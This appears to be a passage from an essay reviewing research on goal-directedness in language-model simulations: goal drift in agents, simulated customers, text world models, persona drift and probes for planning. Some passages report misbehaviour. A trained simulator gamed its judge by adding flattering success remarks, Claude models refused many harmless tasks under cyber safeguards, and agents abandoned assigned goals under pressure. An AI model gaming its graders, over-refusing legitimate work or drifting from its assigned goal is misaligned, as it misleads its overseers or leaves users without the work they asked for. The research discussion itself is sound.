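Goals can also fade over a long text. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models play a portfolio manager at a fictional firm. The prompt gave the manager one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio as low as possible. The profitable stocks all had high emissions, so the manager could not pursue both profit and low emissions. Each quarter, news articles and emails from colleagues pushed the manager towards the competing goal, but nobody ordered it to switch.

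Drift was the difference in the manager's results between two runs. If the manager put 80% of the budget into the right stocks when nobody applied pressure and 60% when somebody did, the drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

All four models, which were from 2024, drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Managers told to maximise profit ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions ended between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell considerably when the prompt added that this was the manager's only goal and that the other should be ignored completely.

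In a harder version, the manager was told to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, but after the longest delay, and under pressure, it kept many of the high-emission stocks it already owned. The other models were also generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

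To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-chasing period with a single repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, even though the original instruction was just as far back in the text. When they instead replaced the manager's past actions with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. They concluded that the models were mainly copying the pattern of earlier replies, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

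If they are right, the manager is acting out of habit, like Dickinson's rat that goes on pressing the lever. But the manager could also be pursuing a different goal. Thirty quarters of buying oil companies are good evidence of what a manager wants, and a model that infers characters from text might give them more weight than one sentence in the prompt. In that case, the model has inferred a new goal for the manager, and the manager is pursuing it well.

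Later experiments give some support to both readings. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the new models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further from the goal. We would expect this if they inferred the manager's goal from the manager's record.

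However, some of the models that took over seemed to have the right goal but still pursued it badly. After a long period of goal switching, they typically put new money into the right stocks but held on to the wrong ones. They also kept naming the original goal, which would be unexpected if they had inferred a new one, so habit seems a better explanation.

Some of the apparent drift came from the instructions. GPT-5-mini had struggled to return to the right portfolio, probably because it misunderstood what the goal required, but it did so consistently when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the manager already held. Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room and report that the effect of inheriting someone else's record depends heavily on the setting.

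### Simulated customers

Companies and researchers often test customer-service systems with user simulators, which are language models prompted to play the customer. *τ*-bench, a widely used test of this kind, instructs the simulated customer to make a request, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and the system being tested has to carry it out using a shop's or airline's database.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that simulated users often fail to stick to their assigned goals over many turns, and proposes keeping a running record of their progress. But comparisons with people suggest that simulated customers are in some ways more dutiful than real ones.

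In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who played the customer in place of the model. The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with human customers and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers seemed to follow their instructions more precisely. They were also more polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

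The simulated customers were easier to serve than the American participants on some tasks and harder on others. On tasks that the service agent completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants. On tasks that it never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants. The two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across all levels of difficulty. The gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

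*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people on 165 *τ*-bench tasks. It combined measures of behaviour, task success and customers' ratings into a similarity score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Only 1.0% of messages from customers simulated by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. The service agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated customers.

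Simulated customers also complained less. A person might call a fee ridiculous and ask why the company can't waive it, whereas a simulated customer would more often try another approach. GPT-4o's customers changed approach in 19.1% of their turns, about twice as often as people did. Zhou and colleagues count this as unrealistic, and it is, but changing approach after a setback is also what William James took as a sign that Romeo was trying to reach Juliet. (The count relies on matching phrases, so it is approximate.)

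### Customers who might not buy

The people in these two studies were playing assigned roles, and someone instructed to return a lamp doesn't have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. In 793 of the conversations, the customer eventually paid.

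Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each one at several points, and asked a language model to write the customer's next message. The model saw the conversation so far and a profile of the customer, with details such as the child's age and education. Another model then rated both the real message and the simulated one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The difference between the ratings shows how much keener the simulated customer was:

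| Simulator | Customers who didn't buy | Customers who bought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with a profile | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, with a profile | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, also told that it could lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Another 21.9% of real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, a real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. A sales agent trained on these simulated customers would therefore learn to be pushy with real ones.

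Chen considers the last column the most important. Telling Claude that the customer could be bored or impatient made both groups of simulated customers less keen but barely changed the gap between them. Chen concludes that the simulator can produce uninterested customers but can't identify which customers should be uninterested, and that prompting therefore won't solve the problem.

That conclusion seems too strong, because even a perfect simulator would usually leave a gap. The real customers knew how much they wanted the service, but the simulator could only infer this from the conversation. Suppose that at some point half the customers are going to buy and half are not, and that their next messages will average 2.6 and 2.3 on the scale, respectively. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups, the best possible simulator will write messages that average 2.45 for both. Those messages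 will be 0.15 too keen for the customers who don't buy and 0.15 not keen enough for those who do, which makes a gap of 0.30.

How much of Chen's gap comes from this depends on how much the earlier messages revealed, which the figures don't show. The errors in the third row of the table go in opposite directions, as an unbiased guesser's would. The simulators in the first two rows were too keen in both groups, which is better evidence of over-agreeableness. A single added instruction removed most of this excess keenness.

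### A weak agent, or an assistant in disguise?

A simulated customer could be too agreeable because the character doesn't want anything very much, or because the character does have a goal but the model's habits as an assistant keep interfering with it.

Chen favours the second explanation. Training rewards assistants for being helpful and keeping a conversation going, and contains few examples of people who say they are busy and then stop replying. The results fit this account but don't test it directly, since neither Chen nor Zhou and colleagues simulated the same customers with both a base model and the assistant trained from it. Chen's customers also had no assigned goal to abandon, because the prompt gave only a profile, from which the model had to infer what such a parent would want.

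The *τ*-bench customers had goals, and in Seshadri and colleagues' comparison they followed their instructions more closely than people did. This suggests that many over-agreeable customers are competent agents that behave as politely as an assistant would. One model trained to play users opened some conversations by introducing itself as the customer-service agent, which looks more like confusion about which role to play than weak pursuit of its goal.

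Prompts can change how simulated agents behave, with mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought success rates closer to those of some groups of people. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A more direct experiment would give a simulated customer the same goal, getting a refund, in two versions. In one, she must find an old receipt, photograph the damage and call back the next day, which takes cooperation and persistence. In the other, she must turn down three friendly offers of store credit. A customer who doesn't care about the refund should do badly in both versions. If she fails because of the assistant's habits, she should find the receipt in the first version but accept the store credit in the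 second.

### Characters who fade

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied how long models stay in character. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models acting as judges rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

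Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and by the end the student hardly seemed to have ADHD. Repeating the whole character description from time to time slowed the later part of the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%.

The most effective method, which slowed the decline by 87%, used a separate model as a monitor. The monitor compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote a specific instruction for the next reply, asking for more of whatever had faded. This is negative feedback, but the monitor detects and corrects the error from outside the student. An experimenter who measured only the student's steadiness might credit the character with persistence that the monitor produced.

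Leins and colleagues take two possible causes of the decline from earlier research but test neither. Models may pay less attention to the original prompt as a conversation grows, and they may tend towards agreeable, socially expected behaviour. The study also had no real students for comparison, so some of the decline could be natural if the friends moved on to subjects where symptoms show less.

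A character can stop being easily distracted and still want the same things, because distractibility is a trait rather than a goal. The student might stop losing track of the conversation and still be just as keen to get out of homework. Persona drift would be evidence against the student's agency only if the student's wants faded too, and the symptom ratings don't measure wants.

### What a low score can mean

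If a courier usually fails to deliver on time, it may be because he isn't trying to, but there are several other explanations, and each calls for a different check:

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | He acts out a familiar scene about ferries | Change which route works and see whether he changes too |
| A different goal | He wants to get home early | See whether another goal predicts his choices better |
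| Too little ability | He can't read the timetable | Test him on the timetable alone |
| A misunderstanding | He thinks the parcel is due tomorrow | State the deadline more clearly |
| A half-hearted character | The story is about a man who hates his job | Ask for a keen courier in the same city |

The last explanation doesn't apply when researchers test an assistant on a task, but it matters a lot in fiction. A good simulation of a lazy courier should get a low score, because a high one would mean the model had failed to write the character in the prompt.

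Everitt and colleagues' formula should rule out lack of ability as the explanation for an agent's failure. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes, an agent that does pursue its goal may still fail consistently because its ability is limited. But the formula doesn't work if the agent lacks the ability entirely. A courier who can't read a timetable at all can do no better than choosing at random, so his score becomes zero divided by zero.

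The score therefore can't show whether something is a simulated process. For example, the simulated terminal with a fixed rule to use the fastest server picks that server both when this is the whole task and when it has ten files to download, so it makes full use of its ability and scores 1. The storm gets no score, because we can't ask it to reach the coast and see how well it can do when it tries.

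## What happens when a model simulates a machine, a physical process or a plot?

To simulate a computer terminal, a language model has to work out what a real one would print, which often depends on things the screen doesn't show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who deletes a file called report.txt. The terminal prints nothing useful. If the user tries to open the file many commands later, the terminal should report that it is missing.

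Researchers call a model that does this job a language world model or text world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a model that takes a state and an action and describes, in text, the state that follows. Most of the interest is practical, because developers train AI agents on websites, databases and terminals, and simulating these avoids the expense of setting up thousands of real ones. The tests that developers use to check these models also show how well a model simulates something without desires.

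### Changes that nobody makes

Suppose a player in a text game turns on the tap above a sink with a cup in it. The player's action starts the water, which then fills the cup whatever the player does next. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of change action-driven and the second environment-driven.

"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" tested GPT-4 on 2,954 steps from 31 games, giving it the complete state of a game and asking for the next state. At best, GPT-4 correctly predicted 77.1% of the changes caused by the player's action and 49.7% of those caused by the game environment. Without the game's rules in the prompt, it never predicted more than 24.4% of the environment's changes correctly. Many of its mistakes involved quantities such as temperature, which take some arithmetic to update.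 When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change together, it tended to focus on the player's action and leave the rest of the game unchanged, even where it could predict the environment's change correctly when asked for that alone.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but this mistake matters for anyone looking for a character's goals in a story. If the world changes only when the main character acts, a courier can stop for lunch and still find the ferry at the pier. He will look more successful than he should, and an experimenter won't be able to tell whether he hurries under time pressure, because he is never under any.

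Errors also compound over successive steps. GPT-4 predicted at most 59.9% of complete steps correctly when something had to change. If the errors were independent, its chance of getting ten such steps in a row right would be at most 0.599¹⁰, or less than 1%.

### When several things change at once

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by removing the need to remember anything or guess any rules. The test has 400 samples from 167 simulated systems, such as a stock portfolio manager or a phone login service. For each sample, the model gets the system's full records, a command and the program code that carries it out. The model has to write the system's reply and list every change to the records.

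Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were almost perfect when the command changed nothing. With one change to make, they updated the records correctly 36% to 72% of the time, and with five changes, 4% of the time at most. Liu and colleagues then built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes:

| Changes to the records | Reply exactly right (range over seven models) | Records exactly right (range over seven models) |
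|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–100% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven happens because some commands make the same change many times, and a model that detects the pattern can fill in the rest. For example, a command might block out consecutive dates in a booking calendar.

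Letting the models reason before answering barely helped. On the original samples that required a change, they got 19% to 25% of the records right with reasoning and 10% to 23% without it.

About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes are unfair to the models, because the correct records included something no model could predict. It depended on the moment the program ran, such as a time of day in fractions of a second. But the models also left out log entries that the code plainly created, and in one case DeepSeek-V3.2 analysed a second company's shares when the command named only one.

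The reply can look right even when the records are wrong, so someone reading the session would think the machine was working. When the original test required five changes, GLM-5 wrote the correct reply 90% of the time and the correct records 2% of the time.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under harder conditions. The model sees only the earlier commands and replies, so it has to work out the current state. GPT-6 Astra did best of 20 models, passing 49.57% of 1,632 tasks, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. On average, the models passed 43.49% of tasks where the action changed nothing and 5.10% of those where it indirectly changed something the command didn't name. Most of the latter tasks also depended on events far back in the session, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the indirect changes and how much from the distance. On tasks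 that combined indirect changes with a decisive event more than 40 turns earlier, GPT-6 Astra passed 33.5%, while the median for the other models was 2.2%.

These results complicate the idea that a simulated process follows rules regardless of the outcome. A simulated booking system that loses track of its bookings has no goal, but it isn't following a booking system's rules either. If a simulacrum fails every test for agency, an experimenter still has to check whether it behaves like the machine it is supposed to be.

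### Training a model to be a computer

The seven models in *EnvSimBench* were general-purpose. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models specifically to simulate environments, including terminals, search engines and phone apps. If the user runs a script, the model writes the output or error message. If the user taps "Buy Now" in a shopping app, it writes the code for the checkout screen.

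Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict real systems' responses from a large collection of recorded sessions, along with texts about law, medicine and other subjects that a simulated system might need. In the second, it was trained on about 7,000 examples in which a written chain of reasoning came before the response. The third stage was reinforcement learning. Another language model compared each response with the real system's and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. For some of the data, a program also checked whether the response was correct, and this check counted for a tenth of the reward.

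The reasoning can be elaborate. In one case, the model inferred that a web server had never started because a program it needed was missing. From this, it predicted that a request to the server would fail silently, so the next command would receive empty input and print a particular error.

The Qwen Team built a test of 2,170 responses from real sessions. A language model again marks each prediction against the real output. The contents of a file the user has just written must match exactly, but a process number or timestamp only has to be plausible, which avoids the unfairness in *EnvSimBench*. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.25 and about four points above the same model without the special training. Search was the hardest area, with no model scoring above 38.

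A plausible simulation can still be inaccurate. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 56.39 on its makers' test, better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but passed only 14.46% of tasks on the stricter GlobeBench. There it did worse than the median general-purpose model on 14 of the 19 skills tested.

During the reinforcement learning, the model also started adding remarks to its simulated output, for example that an operation had succeeded and every field was correctly filled in, because the judge gave higher marks to responses that contained them. The Qwen Team reduced this by giving no credit for such remarks where the output had to match exactly, and by relying partly on the program's checks.

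The simulated machine made these remarks because such remarks had scored well in training, though the machine itself gained nothing from the scores. Training plays the same role here as the thermostat's designers. A reader who saw only the finished text might conclude that the machine was trying to make a good impression.

### A search engine that hides the answer

Developers often want a simulated machine to be unhelpful, because an agent that practises only on easy systems learns bad habits. The Qwen Team used a simulated search engine to train another AI agent. They gave the simulator the answer the agent was looking for and instructed it to return results that "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent would open full web pages instead of relying on the summaries.

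Agents that practised on a simulated search engine went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while agents that practised on a real one dropped to 1.5. The agents that practised on the simulation also did slightly better on a test of real web research, scoring 50.3% against 45.6%.

A normal search engine's results don't depend on the user's goal in this way. In one of the Qwen Team's invented worlds, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. Suppose two users search for "Mars settlement 2030", but one needs to know how many people live there and the other needs the governor's name. A program that matches words to pages would show them the same results. The simulated engine should hide 430 from the first user and can show it to the second. Its output depends on what the user would gain from it, which is the kind of dependence the causal test for agents is meant to detect.

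However, a filter that deleted "430" from the first user's results would pass the same test. An experimenter could tell the two apart by adding a page that gives the population by district as 210, 130 and 90. The filter would let the page through because the total doesn't appear on it. Something trying to keep the answer from the user would hide at least one district's figure. It should also stop hiding information once it learns that the user already has the answer.

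Even if the search engine in the story passes those tests too, I would not call it an agent. The concealment comes from whoever is arranging the results. The instruction adds this arranger as a separate candidate for agency, much like the implied author of the disaster story.

Other instructions specify an outcome without changing the machine. One of the Qwen Team's prompts describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space and adds that an installation should fail when the space runs out. In a normal session, the described state leads to the specified outcome, but the two would conflict if the user first deleted some large files. A machine that follows its own rules would then complete the installation. If the installation failed anyway because the network had gone down, the simulation would be aiming at failure and finding a new way to reach it, as Romeo finds a new way past the wall.

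Developers have built other environments with similar aims. *SafeAgent* (2025) describes two versions of a simulator for software tools. The standard version predicts what a tool would return. The adversarial version also receives a description of what could go wrong in the task and returns results that create that danger, such as an email with a phishing link. *GenEnv* (2025) describes a model that invents tasks for an agent in training and uses the agent's recent success rate to keep them at a target level of difficulty, much as a thermostat uses the temperature to control heating.

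### An agent behind the scenery

Long and colleagues go further and use one AI agent to play the environment for another. The agent being simulated for gives commands, such as "open the fridge", and the agent playing the environment decides what happens. The environment agent can consult a reference book that a model compiled from recordings of the real environment, and it keeps a record of the current state and a memory of the session so far. It then proposes a reply and a list of changes to that state, and an ordinary program checks the proposal before saving it.

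The second agent has a goal in a fairly strong sense, since it chooses what to look up based on what it still needs to know. I don't think this means the kitchen in the text has a goal too. Someone who calculates a tide table by hand wants the table to be right, but that doesn't mean the tide wants anything. As long as the second agent is aiming for an accurate reply, a locked cupboard will stay locked however badly the first agent needs what is inside.

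An experimenter can check this by changing what the first agent needs while keeping the kitchen the same. If the cupboard now opens, the agent producing the scenery must care about something besides accuracy. The hidden search answer is an example, because its producer's goal concerned what the user would find out. An agent behind a process makes the process look purposeful only when the agent's goal concerns what happens in the story.

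The distinction also applies to a single model that reasons before it answers. Across 129 responses, Qwen-AgentWorld interrupted its reasoning with "Wait!" 1,347 times to reconsider, and some of these interruptions concerned what the user knew. The model deliberated at length to produce a few lines of output from a terminal that does not itself deliberate.

### Commands that succeed when they should fail

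Simulated customers tend to be too agreeable, possibly because the models that play them have learned to be helpful assistants. If the same habit affected simulated machines, we would expect commands to work when they should fail.

A model simulating a game can accept commands that the real game would reject. Long and colleagues had an agent do household tasks in a simulation of ALFWorld, a text game, run by a model with only an ordinary prompt. They then replayed the agent's commands in the real game. The agent completed 97% of the tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of those sequences of commands worked in the real game. In one example, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues using "put", which the game doesn't accept. The simulation accepted the command and continued as though the box had moved. When the environment agent with the reference book ran the simulation, it replied that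 nothing had happened, and the agent doing the tasks eventually found the right command, "move". In that version, 88% of tasks succeeded in the simulation and 85% in the replay.

The difference would be easy to miss if the same model also decided whether the agent had succeeded. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini both to simulate the environment and to judge success in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They also describe a model with no customer record to consult that made up an address and a date of birth. Their agents still improved on tests with properly programmed databases, so an inaccurate simulation can be useful for training.

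The evidence that assistant habits cause the false successes is much weaker. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a model predicted that an agent would pick up a bottle of soap when the game's real reply was "Nothing happens." The paper attributes this to overgeneralisation, since the model had just seen several similar commands work. *MiraBench* (2026) reports the same bias in models that generate video of robots. One model was told to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but showed it succeeding. These models have no chat assistant habits, and the paper attributes the bias to training data that mostly showed robots succeeding.

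Developers can also introduce the bias when they clean the data. For apps and websites, the Qwen Team removed training examples in which an action had no visible effect, because otherwise the model might learn to copy the previous screen. This precaution is sensible, but it may also teach a model that every tap has a visible effect.

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject valid commands. Liu and colleagues describe a command that added three wildlife sightings to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them because of their latitudes, which were valid. An assistant that was eager to please wouldn't invent reasons to refuse. The models in Saban and colleagues' test also did no worse when the correct reply was an error than when the command should have worked.

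Refusals are the clearest intrusion from outside the simulation. In Saban and colleagues' test, four Claude models declined to answer 3,696 times, with Claude Fable 5 refusing 1,309 of the 1,632 tasks. Nearly all of these refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards against requests that might help with cyberattacks, which can also block harmless security work. Since a real terminal doesn't reject commands for looking suspicious, the refusals are evidence only of the company's precautions, not of how the simulated machine behaves.

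No published experiment seems to have measured whether assistant training itself makes simulated commands succeed more often. Researchers could test this by giving the same sessions to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. They could also vary the outcome the user hopes for. In one session, a user tries to open a protected file because she needs its contents. In another, a security tester types the same command to check that the protection works, hoping to see "permission denied". If the model's output favors what users hope for, the file should open more often for the first user. If the training data just contained too many commands that work, the file should open about equally often for both.

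### Physical processes as numbers

Text about physical processes usually has people in it, such as an implied forecaster or a player who turns on a tap. A plain list of measurements mostly leaves people out.

In *LLMs Learn Governing Principles of Dynamical Systems*, Toni Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models series of numbers from simple mathematical systems, without specially training or instructing the models. The models' predictions came closer to the system's true rule as the series got longer. So a language model can learn a process from its past behaviour alone, at least when the process is simple.

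One well-known system of this kind describes an animal population as a fraction x of the largest possible one:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 2.5, a population that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, then to 0.6, and stays there. One that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.625, 0.586, 0.607 and 0.597, getting closer to 0.6. If a disease kills some of the animals, the population returns to 0.6. On a loose reading, this is plasticity and persistence, as with the marble in the bowl.

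However, the population settles at 0.6 only while r stays the same. If the food supply shrinks and r falls to 2, the population drops from 0.6 to 0.48 and then settles at 0.5. An experimenter could give a model the values from before and after the change and let it continue the series. If the model is following the process, its continuation should stay near 0.5. If its continuation drifts back to 0.6, the model is most likely copying the earlier part of the series, although someone who saw only the numbers might think the population was trying to recover.

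The experimenter should check each step separately, because small errors make some processes impossible to follow for long. In the logistic map with r = 4, a small error roughly doubles at each step on average. If the prompt rounds the population to three decimal places, the initial error may be 0.0005, which grows to about 0.5 after ten steps. Even a model that applied the rule perfectly would then produce completely different numbers from the real system.

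A model that simulates a process well in numbers may not do so in words, and GPT-4's trouble with temperatures in text games suggests that words are harder. A useful test would be to ask a model to continue a storm's track from bare coordinates, and then from the same coordinates under a headline that mentions a town. If the track bends towards the town only when the headline is present, the headline is responsible, whether it suggests a bulletin or a disaster story.

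### Happy endings

A plot can also keep reaching the same kind of ending, whether or not the characters want it. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared stories by language models with stories by people and found that the models' stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension. In such a story, a thief and a shopkeeper might end up running the shop together even though the thief wanted to escape and the shopkeeper wanted revenge.

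A happy ending that always occurs is no evidence of an implied author who likes happy endings until we find a case where that goal would lead to something different. The same is true of inferring a goal from a courier who takes the bridge every morning.

One such case is a story whose author needs a bad ending. Suppose a model writes a story for a leaflet warning children about swimming in a flooded quarry. A safety officer writing it would have the swim go wrong. If the boy in the model's story has a lovely afternoon and goes home for ice cream, the model has kept the happy ending even though it defeats the leaflet's purpose. Habit, like that of Dickinson's rat, explains this better than any aim of the implied author.

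An experimenter could also block the usual route to the ending. Suppose that 90 out of 100 stories about a lost girl end with a neighbour finding her. If the prompt sends the neighbour abroad and 88 stories still end well because someone else, such as a bus driver, or even a dog finds her, then the happy ending doesn't depend on a stock scene about neighbours. The happy ending still might not be a goal, because if every scene is a little more likely to go well than badly, most stories will end happily without anything looking ahead to the ending.

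The lack of tension that Tian and colleagues found fits this second explanation better. A writer aiming at a happy ending can include a detour like the frog's and let the girl get thoroughly lost first, but if every sentence leans towards good news, she will rarely be in much danger.

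## Can looking inside the model settle whether a goal is being pursued?

A language model that writes towards a happy ending can produce the same stories as one that just favours good news in every sentence. They should differ internally, because the first model must form a representation of the ending early in the story, and that representation must influence the steps leading to it.

For each token, a network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, in a series of stages called layers. Researchers can read information from activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. To find out whether a model keeps track of the weather in a story, they could record its activations at the end of several hundred stories and label each set "raining" or "dry". They would then train the probe on most of the sets and test it on the rest.

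If the probe does well on stories it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about the weather, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe might also infer the weather from other clues, such as umbrellas, even if the model never did.

### A walker in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled a walker in a maze. In the prompt, the researchers drew the maze with symbols (A for the walker, G for the goal and # for walls) and asked for the shortest route. At every step, the model reasoned in writing and chose a direction, and an ordinary program then moved the walker and drew the new grid.

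The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from empty rooms to mazes with no loops. Arghal and colleagues ran the walker ten times on each of 300 grids and used a route-finding program to check whether each move was on a shortest route. The share of moves that were on a shortest route was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% in empty rooms and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

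These mistakes show that mazes are hard for the model, but they are little evidence of whether the walker was trying to reach the goal. The researchers therefore changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by rotating or reflecting a grid, exchanging its rows and columns, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. A walker with a fixed habit of drifting towards the top right would have done much worse once the goal was at the bottom left.

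In another set of grids, the walker had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the walker still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the detour repeats a familiar pattern from games. The other 83% of runs fit the assigned goal better.

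The researchers then trained a probe to identify what was in each square from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, the probe got 75.7% of squares right. It missed many walls and spread the walker and the goal over several neighbouring squares, although its best guess for the position of either was on average less than two steps off.

A walker with a bad map can go the wrong way while trying to reach the goal, so Arghal and colleagues checked the wrong moves against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of those moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

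I give that figure less weight than they do. Two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The reverse comparison also suggests the model had better information than the probe found. When a move looked wrong on the decoded map, it was right in the real maze between 61.1% and 86.6% of the time, depending on grid size.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. A probe that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It predicted longer sequences better before reasoning, when it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because a walker often keeps moving in the same direction. Arghal and colleagues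 think reasoning shifts the model's emphasis from the layout of the maze to the next step.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with similar results, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model on a grid with a key and a door. It used probes to estimate where the model placed the walker, and inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each square. It then used these estimates to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. Reasoning cut this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the walker's position became harder to decode. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new choices after reasoning, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in three cases where the walker hit a wall, the model had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

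### Choosing the rhyme first

The maze prompt includes the goal, so it is no surprise that a probe can find it. Rhymes are a better test of planning because the word that will end the next line isn't in the prompt.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the second line began, although they had set out to show that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

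If a simulated agent is pursuing a goal here, it is the implied poet, since the man with the carrot isn't trying to rhyme. The poet seems to aim at a particular word, because changing that word changes the line leading up to it. It is less clear that the poet aims at a rhyme. A poet who wanted one would have rejected "green", unless the edit was too strong for the poet to correct.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as having an internal representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Being able to decode the future word isn't enough. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and a storm on a steady course are both easy to predict many steps ahead, but neither plans anything.

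The simplest test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which needs "an" next if the following word is "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals were studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" in such cases. Switching off the internal activity for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but that rhyme rarely affected the rest of the line.

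*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models doing rhymes and question answering. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models relied on the last word of the first line even though the rhyme was readable at the line break.

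### The reporter and the thief

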